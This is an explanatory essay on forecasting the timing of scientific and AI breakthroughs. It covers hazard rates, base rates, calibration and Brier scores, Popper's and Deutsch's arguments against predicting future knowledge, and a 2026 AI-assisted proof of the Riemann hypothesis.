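# Can the timing of scientific and AI breakthroughs be forecast?

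## What it means to forecast a discovery

Forecasting a discovery means saying in advance what researchers will find, or when they will find it. Researchers make such guesses when they choose topics, funders when they choose proposals, and hiring committees when they choose candidates. Aaron Clauset (2021), in *Prediction and it limits for scientific discovery*, traces the wish to predict discoveries back nearly 150 years, to the Polish philosopher Bolesław Prus. Little came of it for most of the twentieth century, partly because good data were scarce and partly because most people were content to ask an expert. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict today what people will know only tomorrow, and the physicist David Deutsch argued that events which depend on such knowledge cannot even have a probability. People still make these forecasts, and the predicted dates of many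 have now passed.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. A week before the release, the crowd on Metaculus, a website that pools and scores the predictions of thousands of forecasters, expected a proof around 2035. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cautions that many forecasters never update their numbers, so the crowd's real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still much later than 2026.

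The crowd's forecast was off by about nine years. How bad that is depends on exactly what the crowd was forecasting and how much anyone can learn from a single miss by forecasters who give probabilities.

### Whether, what and when

Forecasting a discovery can mean predicting whether it will happen, what it will be, or when it will come, and people often confuse these questions. Peter Higgs and several other physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, as part of the mechanism that gives other particles their mass. Physicists came to expect that it would be found, but they could not work out a date from the theory. They found it in 2012, once the Large Hadron Collider at CERN could generate enough energy to produce it.

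Schindler's *Kuhn on Scientific Discovery* uses the Higgs to illustrate a distinction that the historian of science Thomas Kuhn drew in 1962. Theory prepares scientists for some discoveries before anyone observes the object, and the finding is then "occasion only for congratulations, not for surprise". Other discoveries are unexpected. Wilhelm Röntgen came upon X-rays in 1895 when a coated screen glowed as his cathode-ray tube discharged. No theory of the day predicted the rays or ruled them out. Nobody in 1894 could have asked when X-rays would be discovered, so any track record of dated forecasts covers only the discoveries that someone could describe beforehand.

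A content forecast predicts what people will discover or how it will work. A timing forecast predicts when they will reach a stated point, and need not predict how. The Riemann crowd predicted one part of the content well. On a separate question in Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, it gave a 92% chance that the hypothesis would turn out true if anyone settled it by 2100. The argument was harder to predict. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that a proof would almost certainly need a new kind of mathematics, or a link between two areas that nobody had yet connected.

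A forecast can also get a quantity right but miss what it will consist of. Tim Harford, the Financial Times columnist, retells a story from the strategist Kees van der Heijden about planners at a large maker of mainframe computers. They had carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but had not thought seriously about whether people would buy that power as mainframes, laptops or game consoles. Their forecast might have been perfect but still of little use to a company that sold mainframes.

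Timing forecasts need a target that people can check. Harford describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock dealt with experts whose predictions were too vague to be wrong by tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline, and waiting. A milestone is an event defined precisely enough that people can later say whether and when it happened. Many discoveries don't meet that definition, even in hindsight. Joseph Priestley made oxygen in 1774 but mistook it for another gas. Antoine Lavoisier concluded in 1777 that it was a distinct gas, but held false beliefs about its nature that chemists took decades to drop. Kuhn could say only that the discovery fell between 1774 and 1777, "or shortly thereafter", so a bet made in 1770 on the year of the discovery could not have been settled.

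Precise wording causes its own problems, because it can exclude events that forecasters have in mind. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems, including the Riemann Hypothesis, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The question requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal, and the median answer was December 2035. Levent Alpöge worked on the Riemann Hypothesis jointly with Claude and published 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Lean community certified the result a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Read strictly, the question does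 not count this result, although its forecasters presumably had such an event in mind.

### Breakthroughs and routine progress

A result counts as a breakthrough here if it needed ideas that nobody had when the forecast was made, so whether it counts depends on the date of the forecast. Alpöge's timeline of the results that led to his proof begins on 6 October 2026, so the proof was a breakthrough for a forecaster in July. He has said that the discovery came late on 15 November, and that he then asked Anthropic's chief executive whether he could announce it. For anyone he told on the 16th, only the timing of the announcement was still uncertain.

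Routine progress is improvement in a measured quantity at the rate seen in past data, whatever ideas produce it. Discovery can also be routine in this sense. *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery* (2009) fits curves to the sizes of newly found mammal species, minor planets and chemical elements. The curves give testable predictions of the average size of future finds, and the running totals of finds follow a roughly S-shaped path. A zoologist can use such a curve to predict the average size of next year's new mammals without knowing which species they will be.

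Discoveries fall on a continuum between these extremes, with no natural dividing line. In a 2017 essay, Clauset, Daniel Larremore and Roberta Sinatra arranged 17 discoveries from unexpected to expected. Penicillin, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and the background radiation left over from the Big Bang are towards the unexpected end, while gravitational waves, the structure of DNA and the sequence of the human genome are towards the expected end. These placements are judgements, and judgements of importance can come late. CU Boulder's *The possibilities and limits of using data to predict scientific discoveries* (2017) mentions a 1935 paper by Einstein on quantum mechanics that was cited only modestly for decades before physicists came to treat it as one of the most important in the field.

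Others have tried to put numbers on the slope. *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise* (2019) treats each paper or patent as a combination of problems, methods, journals and fields, models how likely each combination is, and counts the improbable ones as surprises. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures jumps in years. Suppose a quantity that had been growing by two units a year stood at 600 five years ago and now leaps to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. Using convenient round numbers as cut-offs, AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. By this measure, the highest temperature at which any material superconducts jumped 26 years with one material in 1986 and 140 years with another in 1987.

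A surprising discovery may not change the measured quantity much. Penicillin ranks near the top of Clauset's scale of surprise, but it did not produce a jump of even ten years' worth of progress in reducing American deaths from syphilis. AlexNet, the neural network that won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012, did not produce such a jump in the contest's error rates either, although there were only two years of earlier results to compare it with. Particle accelerators have gained energy through several changes of design, also without such a jump. Someone could have forecast these quantities well by extending past trends, without knowing about the inventions that kept the trends going.

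### The hazard rate

For a milestone that nobody yet knows how to reach, the simplest timing forecast treats success as a random event that arrives at a steady rate. The hazard rate, h, is the chance per unit of time that the thing happens, given that it has not happened yet. Cut the next t years into n short slices. The chance of success in each slice is about ht/n, so the chance of passing through all of them without success is (1 − ht/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−ht) as the slices shrink. That leaves

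chance of success by time t = 1 − exp(−ht)

and the median wait is the time at which this reaches one half:

median wait = ln 2 / h, or about 0.69 / h.

If h is a constant 2% a year, the median wait is 0.69 / 0.02, or about 35 years. The chance of success is about 2% within one year and 1 − exp(−0.1), or about 9.5%, within five. One group of Metaculus forecasters implied a similar rate in November 2025, when their median date for Riemann was December 2059. Under a constant hazard, a median date of 2059 and a 2% chance in the next twelve months are the same forecast, although they may sound different.

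This calculation gives a forecast of timing but not of content, so a forecaster can make it without knowing how the discovery will come about. The result depends on h and on the assumption that h is constant. At a constant 2% a year, the median wait is about 35 years, and after 30 years without success it is still a further 35 years or so. If h changes, the calculation uses the hazard added up over the whole period instead of ht, and the results can be very different. A hazard that starts at 2% a year and doubles every year gives a median wait of about 4.6 years, although the two forecasts look much the same in the first year.

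Forecasters are usually also unsure of h, and this alone makes their estimate of it fall as years pass without a discovery. Suppose someone gives even odds to a hazard of 10% a year and one of 0.5%. The average starts at 5.25%. After 20 years of failure, the higher rate looks unlikely and the average has dropped to about 1.7%, though the problem is no harder.

Real forecasts have this shape, with a hazard that falls over time. In July 2025, the Metaculus page for *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (casens, 2021) also showed the crowd's forecast for when the Collatz conjecture would be resolved. That conjecture holds that repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one, always leads to 1. The median date was July 2055, with a quarter of the probability before March 2034 and a quarter after 2146. A constant hazard with the same median would put those two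 dates near 2037 and 2085. The crowd's forecast implies a hazard of about 3.3% a year until 2034 and under 1% after 2055, as one would expect from people who do not know whether the problem is merely hard or close to hopeless.

### Base rates and reference classes

Forecasters usually estimate h from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. The set of past cases they count is the reference class. In these terms, Deutsch's position is that a real breakthrough has no h. Those who disagree with him still have to choose a reference class.

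An AI Impacts study shows how much the estimate depends on the choice. Its researchers examined 38 technological trends, from bridge spans to the speed of messages across the Atlantic, and looked for jumps that clearly broke with the past and equaled a century or more of progress at the earlier rate. Averaged over the trends, such jumps came at a rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, or roughly a 1% chance in a decade. Among trends that had already had one, the rate was 0.2% a year. Pooling every year of every trend gave only about 0.02% a year, largely because some records cover thousands of years with poor data. The same set of cases therefore supports chances per decade that differ by a factor of ten. The researchers also sought out trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and they present their frequencies as a loose upper bound.

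The same difficulty arises in forecasting any single problem. Someone estimating in autumn 2026 when a famous conjecture will be resolved could count how often such conjectures were resolved over the past century, or only since May, when an OpenAI model resolved a well-known problem of Paul Erdős about distances between points. The century has more cases, but the months since May look more like the present. No formula determines which period to use, so the choice depends on the forecaster's knowledge of the field, which the hazard sum leaves out.

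### Calibration and the Brier score

Superforecasters, people with top records in scored forecasting tournaments, gave a 10% probability that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI. One was solved, but that alone doesn't show that they forecast badly, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events occur, which can only be judged over many forecasts. If someone gives 10% to each of twenty unrelated events and eight of them happen, bad luck is an implausible explanation, because a calibrated forecaster would see eight or more in fewer than one in two thousand such runs.

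The standard way to grade a set of forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The superforecasters' 10% scores (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81, on that one question, which looks very poor. But a forecaster who says 10% on ten questions, one of which comes true, averages 0.09.

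The Brier score poorly separates good forecasters from bad ones when events are rare. Suppose the true chance is 10% on every question. A forecaster who says 10% will average 0.09, and one who says 2%, wrong by a factor of five, will average about 0.096. If the questions are independent, it takes around 225 of them before that gap reaches twice its standard error. Forecasters do not get 225 questions about breakthroughs at a time, and the questions they get are seldom independent. A crowd that underrated AI's progress in mathematics would have predicted too late a date for many conjectures at once, and dozens of misses with one cause are little more evidence about its judgement than a single miss.

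## Popper's argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted

Popper was arguing against historicism, not writing about prediction markets or forecasts of when particular events will happen. Historicism was his name for the belief that history follows fixed laws towards a settled end, so that a social scientist who knew the laws could predict the outcome. His main example was Marxism, because Marxists held that the laws of economics would inevitably bring capitalism worsening crises and eventual overthrow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he was briefly a Marxist around 1919 and came to think that historicism could lead to totalitarian government.

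He published *The Poverty of Historicism* as journal articles in the 1940s and as a book in 1957. In the preface to the book he admitted that the articles had shown only that historicism was a poor method, and announced that he had since found a refutation. It has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
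3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical science of history to match theoretical physics.
5. The basic aim of historicism is therefore mistaken, and historicism collapses.

Nearly all of the argument depends on step 2. Popper's short defence of it is that if human knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* illustrates this with the internet, which would have become part of the knowledge of 1957 if anyone then had had a clear idea of it and how it would work. Popper found the short defence convincing but accepted that it was not a logical proof. He said he had a proof, but he published it in full only in 1982, in *The Open Universe*.

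Popper's five-step argument still allows for economists to test a theory by predicting that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. It rules out historical forecasts only to the extent that the growth of knowledge affects the outcome. A demographer in 2026 can estimate quite well how many sixty-year-olds a country will have in 2040, because those people are already forty-six. A medical breakthrough could change the figure, but probably not by much. The demographer has much less evidence for predicting how those people will earn a living.

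Popper argued that astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead, without adding any "if", because they combine a conditional law with a measurement. The law gives the future positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon for any given starting positions and speeds, and astronomers measure the actual ones. He held that long-range forecasts of this kind work only for systems that are well isolated, stationary and recurrent, such as the solar system. Modern society is not such a system, so the success of eclipse forecasts doesn't support historicists' claim that they can predict its future.

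Popper also argued that historicists mistake trends, such as technical progress, for laws. A law holds everywhere, whereas a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. He accepted that trends exist and can be useful to watch, but denied that anyone could base unconditional predictions on them. In his terms, a forecaster who extends a falling cost curve is making a conditional prediction, which assumes that whatever has kept the cost falling will continue to do so.

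### Why a predictor cannot foretell its own results

The stronger proof concerns a scientific predictor, either a person or a calculating machine, that tries to predict its own future results. Popper first worked on it in two 1950 papers about indeterminism in physics. The proof assumes that the world is deterministic and that the predictor knows all its laws and calculates without error. For example, someone might ask such a machine at 9 a.m. what answer it will give to a certain problem at noon.

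A machine asked at nine to predict its own state at noon must reply before noon. Its calculation must also take account of everything it does in those three hours that affects the result, including making the prediction. Takács illustrates this difficulty in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* with a man named Peter, whose brain is deterministic. From the laws L and a full description S of his brain, a computer deduces the decision P that he will make, and Peter reads P on the screen. His brain now contains information that S did not include. The computer has to start again from S together with P, but Peter will read the new prediction too, so each prediction leaves out the effect of his reading it.

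That regress is weaker than it looks. Reading the forecast changes Peter's brain, but it need not change his decision. Someone who reads that he will order coffee may well order it. Self-description is also possible, since programmers can write a program that prints its own complete text.

Time is a more serious obstacle. To predict the answer it will give at noon, the machine must carry out the reasoning that leads to that answer, and it cannot run faster than itself. If it finds a shortcut and has the answer by ten, it has solved the problem at ten, not predicted the result. Popper concluded that self-prediction can succeed only after the event, when it is too late to count as prediction.

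Popper then extended the proof to whole societies. Predictors that exchange their results form one larger predictor, which cannot predict its own results either. So no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge, which is what step 2 requires. The proof also covers any machines the society uses, including AI systems used to predict discoveries.

### Devices that defy a forecast

A related argument, which philosophers call the paradox of predictability, concerns a system that reacts to the forecast. Suppose a machine will light either a red or a blue bulb at noon, and a predictor with unlimited computing power must record its forecast at 11:59 by pressing a red or a blue button. A simple sensor detects which button it presses and lights the other bulb, so the forecast is wrong whichever button the predictor chooses. Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the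 Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, considers it easy to establish that such a device is physically possible.

Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers revived the paradox in 2010 and argued that it arises because a prediction is itself a physical event. As Takács summarises their view, the paradox requires that the predictor is part of the world it predicts, that the system receives the forecast, and that the system acts against it. An observer outside the universe, who did not have to reveal the prediction, could foresee both the button and the bulb.

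Victor Gijsbers disagreed in 2023, tracing the paradox to the halting problem. This is the problem of deciding, for every program, whether it will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved that no program can solve it. On this account, being outside the universe doesn't help an observer if the system can run the same procedure the observer uses to calculate. Rummens replied in 2024 that this was a formal construction that doesn't apply to physical agents, but Takács sides with Gijsbers.

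For scientific discovery, it matters little who is right, because researchers seldom try to prove a forecast wrong. A forecast does not change the facts about prime numbers, and mathematicians do not hold back proofs to falsify it. Forecasts can change how hard people work on a problem, but if they react gradually, a published forecast can still come true. Suppose that publishing a date of 2040 would spur rival teams to get a result in 2035, and that each year earlier the published date is, the result arrives half a year sooner. Publishing 2035 would then bring the result in mid-2032, and publishing 2030 would bring it in 2030, as forecast.

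David Wolpert, in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems*, proved a more general limit that doesn't depend on anyone defying a prediction. No physical computer can correctly predict the future of every system outside it before that future arrives, even when given the system's current state. Wolpert treats a computer's inputs and outputs as ways of dividing up all the possible histories of the universe, so the proof does not depend on how the computer works. It holds for infinitely fast computers, for computers that include human beings, and even for a computer whose input already contains the right answer.

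Wolpert compares the reasoning to the liar paradox, but with two computers instead of one that refers to itself. In a simplified version, computer A must predict whether B will answer yes, and computer B must predict whether A will answer no. A is right only if the two answers match, and B is right only if they differ, so at least one computer is wrong. The proof assumes that a second, equally powerful computer could exist somewhere in the universe, which Wolpert takes to be true for any computer that people can build.

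Wolpert's theorem rules out a predictor that is always right. It does not establish how often a predictor must fail, so a forecaster who missed one contrived question in a million would be consistent with it. People who give probabilities expect some misses, so the theorem does not disprove their claims.

### The invention of the wheel

Alasdair MacIntyre, in *After Virtue* (1981), turned Popper's argument into a story. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. The listener asks what a wheel is. The speaker describes a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because the speaker has just invented it by describing it. MacIntyre argued that nobody can predict the invention of a radically new concept, because the forecaster would have to spell the concept out and would thereby invent it. He used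 the argument against social scientists who claimed to have predictive laws, and against managers whose authority rested on such claims.

Nassim Taleb retells the story in *The Black Swan* (2007) with a Stone Age historical thinker who must write a report on the future for the tribe's chief planner. A report that omits the wheel will miss most of what matters, and a thinker who can describe the wheel is already on the way to building one. Taleb connects this with a rule of probability, the law of iterated expectations: if someone expects to expect a thing later, they already expect it now. In symbols, where X is the quantity to forecast,

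E[ E[X | later information] ] = E[X].

The rule allows forecasts but constrains them. Suppose a forecaster gives a conjecture a 30% chance of being proved by 2040 and knows that a paper due next year will move that forecast to either 90% or 10%. The forecaster must give the move to 90% a one in four chance, so that the weighted average of the two outcomes is 30% (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3). The forecaster knows the forecast will change, but the expected change must be zero, because otherwise they should have changed the forecast already.

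Taleb goes further in the book's prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, arguing that people cannot predict history because they cannot predict the rare events of great consequence that account for so much of it. He invites readers to count the inventions that have appeared since they were born and ask how many "came on a schedule". Readers would have to answer from memory, and people remember surprises more easily. The technological trends that AI Impacts measured mostly ran for long periods without large jumps. Taleb's question is also about when inventions appear, whereas the wheel argument is about what the invention is.

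### Objections to the short argument

Philosophers have doubted Popper's logic since at least 1978, when Peter Urbach asked in the title of a paper whether any of Popper's arguments against historicism was valid. One objection, in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, is that step 2 is true only by definition, because Popper counts something as future knowledge only if nobody has it now. The article compares him to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions.

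The reply is that past experience supplies what the definition leaves out, because people have kept learning things that nobody anticipated. The Mises Wire article itself accepts that this will probably continue. The argument works with that premise added, but the premise is a generalisation from past experience, whereas Popper said he had found a strictly logical reason. Eerik Lagerspetz defended Popper against several critics in 2004 but still concluded that the argument rests on a weak form of historicism. That is plausible, since anyone who relies on the continued growth of knowledge is making a broad forecast about history.

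The article also argues that someone could know part of the future without knowing all of it. Even if Popper is right that the course of history as a whole is unpredictable, a Marxist might still be right that capitalism will fall. A defender of Popper can answer that the fate of capitalism depends on what people learn about managing economic crises. The Marxist would then also have to show that no future discovery would save capitalism, but this answer does not prove the Marxist wrong.

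Others point to people who correctly predicted the content of later discoveries or inventions. At the start of the twentieth century, some people foresaw television without knowing how to build a set. In the 1840s, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier assumed that Newton's mechanics was correct and inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that an unseen planet was pulling on it. Johann Galle then found Neptune close to where Le Verrier had calculated it would be. Popper cited the case as a severe test that Newton's theory had passed.

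The prediction of Neptune is easier to reconcile with step 2 than the forecasts of television are. Le Verrier deduced the planet from a theory that physicists already had, so by 1846 the idea existed and only the observation was missing. The television forecasters could describe what the machine would do, but they had no theory that an engineer could have used to build one. MacIntyre's story makes describing an invention look the same as inventing it, because a wheel is so simple that the two are nearly the same.

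Popper's conclusion also raises a problem for social science. *Scientific innovation and the limits of social scientific prediction* (Rosenberg, 1993) holds that additions to scientific knowledge must survive tests of predictive success. By that standard, economic theories may keep failing if inventions that nobody can foresee keep changing the behaviour economists study. Popper can fall back on conditional predictions, such as what a tariff will do to prices while production methods stay the same. That defence works much better for forecasts over a year or two than for forecasts over fifty.

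### Predictors outside the group

Popper's proof covers a predictor that forecasts its own future knowledge, so it might not apply to an outsider. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found a way for strangers to exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. Three academics independently found essentially the same method and published it in 1977, while GCHQ kept Cocks's work secret until 1997. In 1974 Cocks could have told anyone with clearance what university cryptographers might soon discover, including the formulas, but he could not have said when.

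Popper's argument therefore has a real but narrow exception for the content of discoveries. A predictor who works out the substance of a discovery has already made it, and is only forecasting when others will catch up. Popper could add that Cocks and the academics belonged to one society, whose knowledge had already grown in 1973. Similarly, if a more capable machine described next decade's physics in detail, that physics would already be known this year.

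Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, considered a version of the defiance argument in which a chooser works out what the predictor will conclude and then does something else. This succeeds only if the chooser knows everything the predictor relies on, so a predictor with one extra fact can get ahead. Scriven replied that once the chooser learns the extra fact, there is a new choice that nobody can predict from it. He compared this to Gödel's theorem, by which a formal system of a certain kind always has some sentence it cannot prove, however many axioms mathematicians add. Every predictor therefore has limits, but one predictor may easily foresee a choice that another cannot.

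Outsiders may have more of an advantage in predicting dates. They can count a research group's staff and results and compare it with similar groups without understanding its research problem. Popper's proof does not rule this out, because they are not trying to work out the group's results in advance.

### Dates for things people can already describe

MacIntyre's Stone Age speaker predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. The prediction fails because the speaker has to explain what a wheel is, not because it includes a date. The speaker could have avoided the explanation by predicting that within ten years someone would find a way for two people to move a stone that now takes ten. That is a usable milestone, and the listener would understand it without learning anything about wheels.

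Many real milestones have this form. People described human flight in myths thousands of years before anyone achieved it, and Riemann stated his hypothesis precisely in 1859. Forecasts of when people would fly or prove the hypothesis need not contain any of the knowledge required to do it, so step 2 does not rule them out.

It is also logically possible for people to forecast the dates of their own discoveries, though they may do it badly. Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903. A computer program makes the same kind of forecast when its progress bar estimates that a task will finish in ten minutes. The program does not yet have the result, but it can base the estimate on how much work is left and how fast the work is going.

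A program that is searching for something has no measure of how much work is left. For example, a program might check every possible proof of a conjecture, in order of length, until it finds one that works. It stops if there is a proof and runs forever if there is none. Turing's result means that no general method can tell, for every such search, whether it will stop. Anyone can find out whether the program stops within a trillion steps by running it for that long, but no method gets the answer much faster than this for every program. Popper's point about time therefore applies here to when a result will arrive as well as to what it will be.

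These results rule out a general method that guarantees a date. Forecasters can still estimate a probability from how long similar problems have lasted, for example with a hazard rate. The accuracy of that estimate depends on whether the past cases resemble the present one.

### Breakthroughs nobody can state beforehand

Some breakthroughs, such as X-rays, were so unexpected that nobody could even have asked beforehand when they would happen. Penicillin is a mixed case, because doctors in 1920 could have asked when a drug would cure blood poisoning, but nobody could have asked when a researcher would notice a mould killing bacteria on a forgotten dish.

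A breakthrough can also answer an old question but matter for a different reason. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff showed that the intensity of light inside a closed, evenly heated container depends only on the container's temperature and the light's wavelength, and he challenged physicists to find the formula. A forecaster in 1870 could have made a checkable prediction of when someone would find it. Max Planck found the formula in 1900, but to derive it he had to assume that matter gives off and absorbs energy in fixed amounts. This assumption became the start of quantum theory, and a forecaster in 1870 could not have written a question about it.

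Forecasters can still include such discoveries in a total. Someone might predict that within twenty years a Nobel Prize in physics will go to work on a phenomenon unknown today. That prediction is vague, and judges would have to decide later what counted as unknown. Scriven made the same point about choices, arguing that the less specific a prediction is, the more confident the predictor can be. If someone has ten options, it is easy to predict that they will choose one of the first nine, but this narrows down the choice very little.

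Reaching a milestone that people can already describe often depends on ideas that they cannot yet state. In 1901 Wilbur Wright could say what it would mean to fly, but not how the brothers would solve the remaining problems, so his date was a guess about how long the solutions would take. Likewise, a forecaster who gave a date in July 2026 for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could state the result exactly but not the ideas that a proof would need. Popper's argument allows both forecasts, but Deutsch objects that nobody has any basis for giving either one a probability.

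## Deutsch's claim that such events have no forecastable probability

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing, accepts Popper's argument and takes it further. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he denied that forecasters have grounds even for giving odds on events that new knowledge will affect, such as a proof by 2040 or a catastrophe this century. His reason is that people do not yet know all the possible outcomes, so they cannot know how likely each one is.

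### Prediction and prophecy

Deutsch calls a conclusion about the future a prediction if it follows from a good explanation, and a prophecy if it claims to know what nobody can yet know. He considers an explanation good if it is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details stops it from accounting for the facts. The tilt of the Earth's axis explains the seasons in this way, so the claim that Norway will be cold next January is a prediction. A prophecy may use equations and plenty of data, but its conclusion still depends on knowledge that nobody has created.

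Deutsch accepts some probabilities as predictions. He told the podcaster Joe Walker, in *Against Bayesianism* (2023), that astronomers can work out how likely an object from the asteroid belt is to hit the Earth over the next millennium, because they can explain how those asteroids move. He said they cannot do this for objects from the Oort cloud, a distant shell of icy bodies, or from another galaxy. He also rejected the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, because it depends on what people will learn.

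Deutsch applies the rule to himself. When Walker raised a passage in *The Beginning of Infinity* about humans achieving immortality within the next few lifetimes, Deutsch answered that if he had written that humans would solve the problem within a given number of years, it was a prophecy and a mistake. He stood by the weaker claim that nothing in current biology sets a fixed limit on the human lifespan.

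Deutsch was less strict about *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, a book by the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik. He praised it for explaining why the Soviet system could not last, and said that Amalrik was only five years out. But a country's survival depends heavily on what its rulers and citizens learn, so by Deutsch's own rule the date was a prophecy. Part of the explanation was also wrong, because Amalrik expected a war with China to bring the collapse, and no such war came.

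### Energy in 1900

Deutsch's main example is a forecaster in 1900 who tries to predict how the world will produce energy. Physicists had only just discovered radioactivity, and nobody knew that it could be a source of power, so the forecaster would have left out nuclear energy and could not have given it a probability.

Deutsch imagines that the forecaster somehow learns that nuclear power will exist by the middle of the century. The forecaster might then conclude that people will burn much less coal and oil, so carbon dioxide will not build up in the air. That forecast would also be wrong, because an environmental movement that nobody foresaw in 1900 turned many people against nuclear power.

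The example shows that a list of energy sources drawn up in 1900 would have been incomplete, but it is weaker evidence that nobody could have forecast energy use. In 2000 nuclear power supplied about a sixth of the world's electricity, and fossil fuels still supplied about four-fifths of its energy. A forecaster in 1900 who knew nothing of nuclear power but guessed that people would still mostly burn fossil fuels in 2000 would have been right. That forecaster could also have set aside some probability for a source still undiscovered. Deutsch's objection is that nothing known in 1900 could have given the forecaster a basis for choosing between 2% and 50%.

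### Knowledge without credences

Many forecasters are Bayesians, who hold that a rational person has a credence, or degree of belief between 0 and 1, in any claim, including a scientific theory, and revises it by Bayes' theorem as evidence arrives. Deutsch accepts the theorem. Conditional probabilities are needed, for example, to judge how odd it is that someone's milkman was born in the same small village as they were.

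Deutsch objects to the idea that knowledge grows as people raise their credence in true theories. Following Popper, he holds that people guess at theories and criticise them, and should act on whichever explanation survives while its rivals fail. Evidence cannot raise or lower the credence of a theory that nobody has guessed. A Bayesian in 1900 who assigned all the probability to the known sources of energy would have had none left for nuclear power.

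Deutsch also relies on a theorem that Popper and the philosopher David Miller published in the 1980s. His own recent work on it was one of his subjects with the physicist Sean Carroll in Mindscape's *David Deutsch on Science, Complexity, and Explanation*. The theorem concerns a hypothesis h that implies some evidence e. Learning e usually raises the probability of h. But Popper and Miller argued that the part of h which goes beyond the evidence is the statement "if e, then h", and that its probability changes by

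−(1 − P(h given e)) × (1 − P(e)),

which is never positive.

Suppose someone has rolled a die. Learning that the number is even raises the probability of a six from one in six to one in three. But it lowers the probability of the statement "if the number is even, it is a six" from two in three to one in three. The statement is true of every odd roll as well as of a six, and the odd rolls are now ruled out. Deutsch concludes that evidence never supports the part of a theory that the evidence does not logically imply.

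Critics dispute whether "if e, then h" is the right way to isolate that part. The statement about the die starts out probable mainly because every odd roll makes it true, so its probability must fall once odd rolls are excluded. A gambler who learns that the number is even should still double the probability they assign to a six. The theorem may weaken the case for assigning credences to theories, but it doesn't change the probabilities of events.

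Deutsch's case against giving odds on breakthroughs depends on his view of what a probability is. He holds that it belongs to a physical process, such as shuffling a pack of cards, and not to a person's beliefs about the pack. In his view, past frequencies give probabilities only when someone can explain the process that produced them, and usually nobody can. For a Bayesian, a probability describes what the forecaster knows, so someone who knows little about a process can still give one.

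One way to test the Bayesian view is to score forecasts on questions that new knowledge affects. If the forecasts prove well calibrated, they are informative, whatever probability really is. When Walker asked Deutsch about Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, Deutsch said he was not familiar with it. He could answer that a good past record is another frequency, which nobody should rely on without an explanation.

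### What Deutsch has said about AGI

Deutsch uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean a program that can create new explanations as people do. He is sure that such a program can exist. He told Walker in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)* that a universal computer can be programmed to perform any computation that any physical object can perform, and that a brain is a physical object. In his view, programmers lack only the knowledge of how to write the program.

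In his 2012 Aeon essay "Creative Blocks", Deutsch argued that researchers had made no progress towards AGI in six decades, and that they needed a philosophical account of how people create explanations. He allowed that they might be missing only one idea, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. By his argument, nobody could have predicted when someone would have that idea.

Deutsch has kept to this position. In *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Deutsch and Siskin list the points of a Cambridge talk in which Deutsch called AGI inevitable but very hard, saw no sign that it was imminent, and held that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. In *David Deutsch*, a September 2025 interview for the technology company Sana's podcast, he said that language models let him write perhaps twice as fast and that they were going in a great direction, but "not the AGI direction".

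Deutsch also told Sana's interviewers that his mind would be changed by a book or paper explaining what general intelligence is and how to write a program that has it. He would take that as the sign of AGI, rather than anything a machine did. Until such a theory existed, he said, he could not even estimate whether AGI would take a long time or come fast.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a test of what a machine could do, in which a future GPT-8 solves quantum gravity and tells the story of how it did so. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch replies that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, not turning prompts into output.

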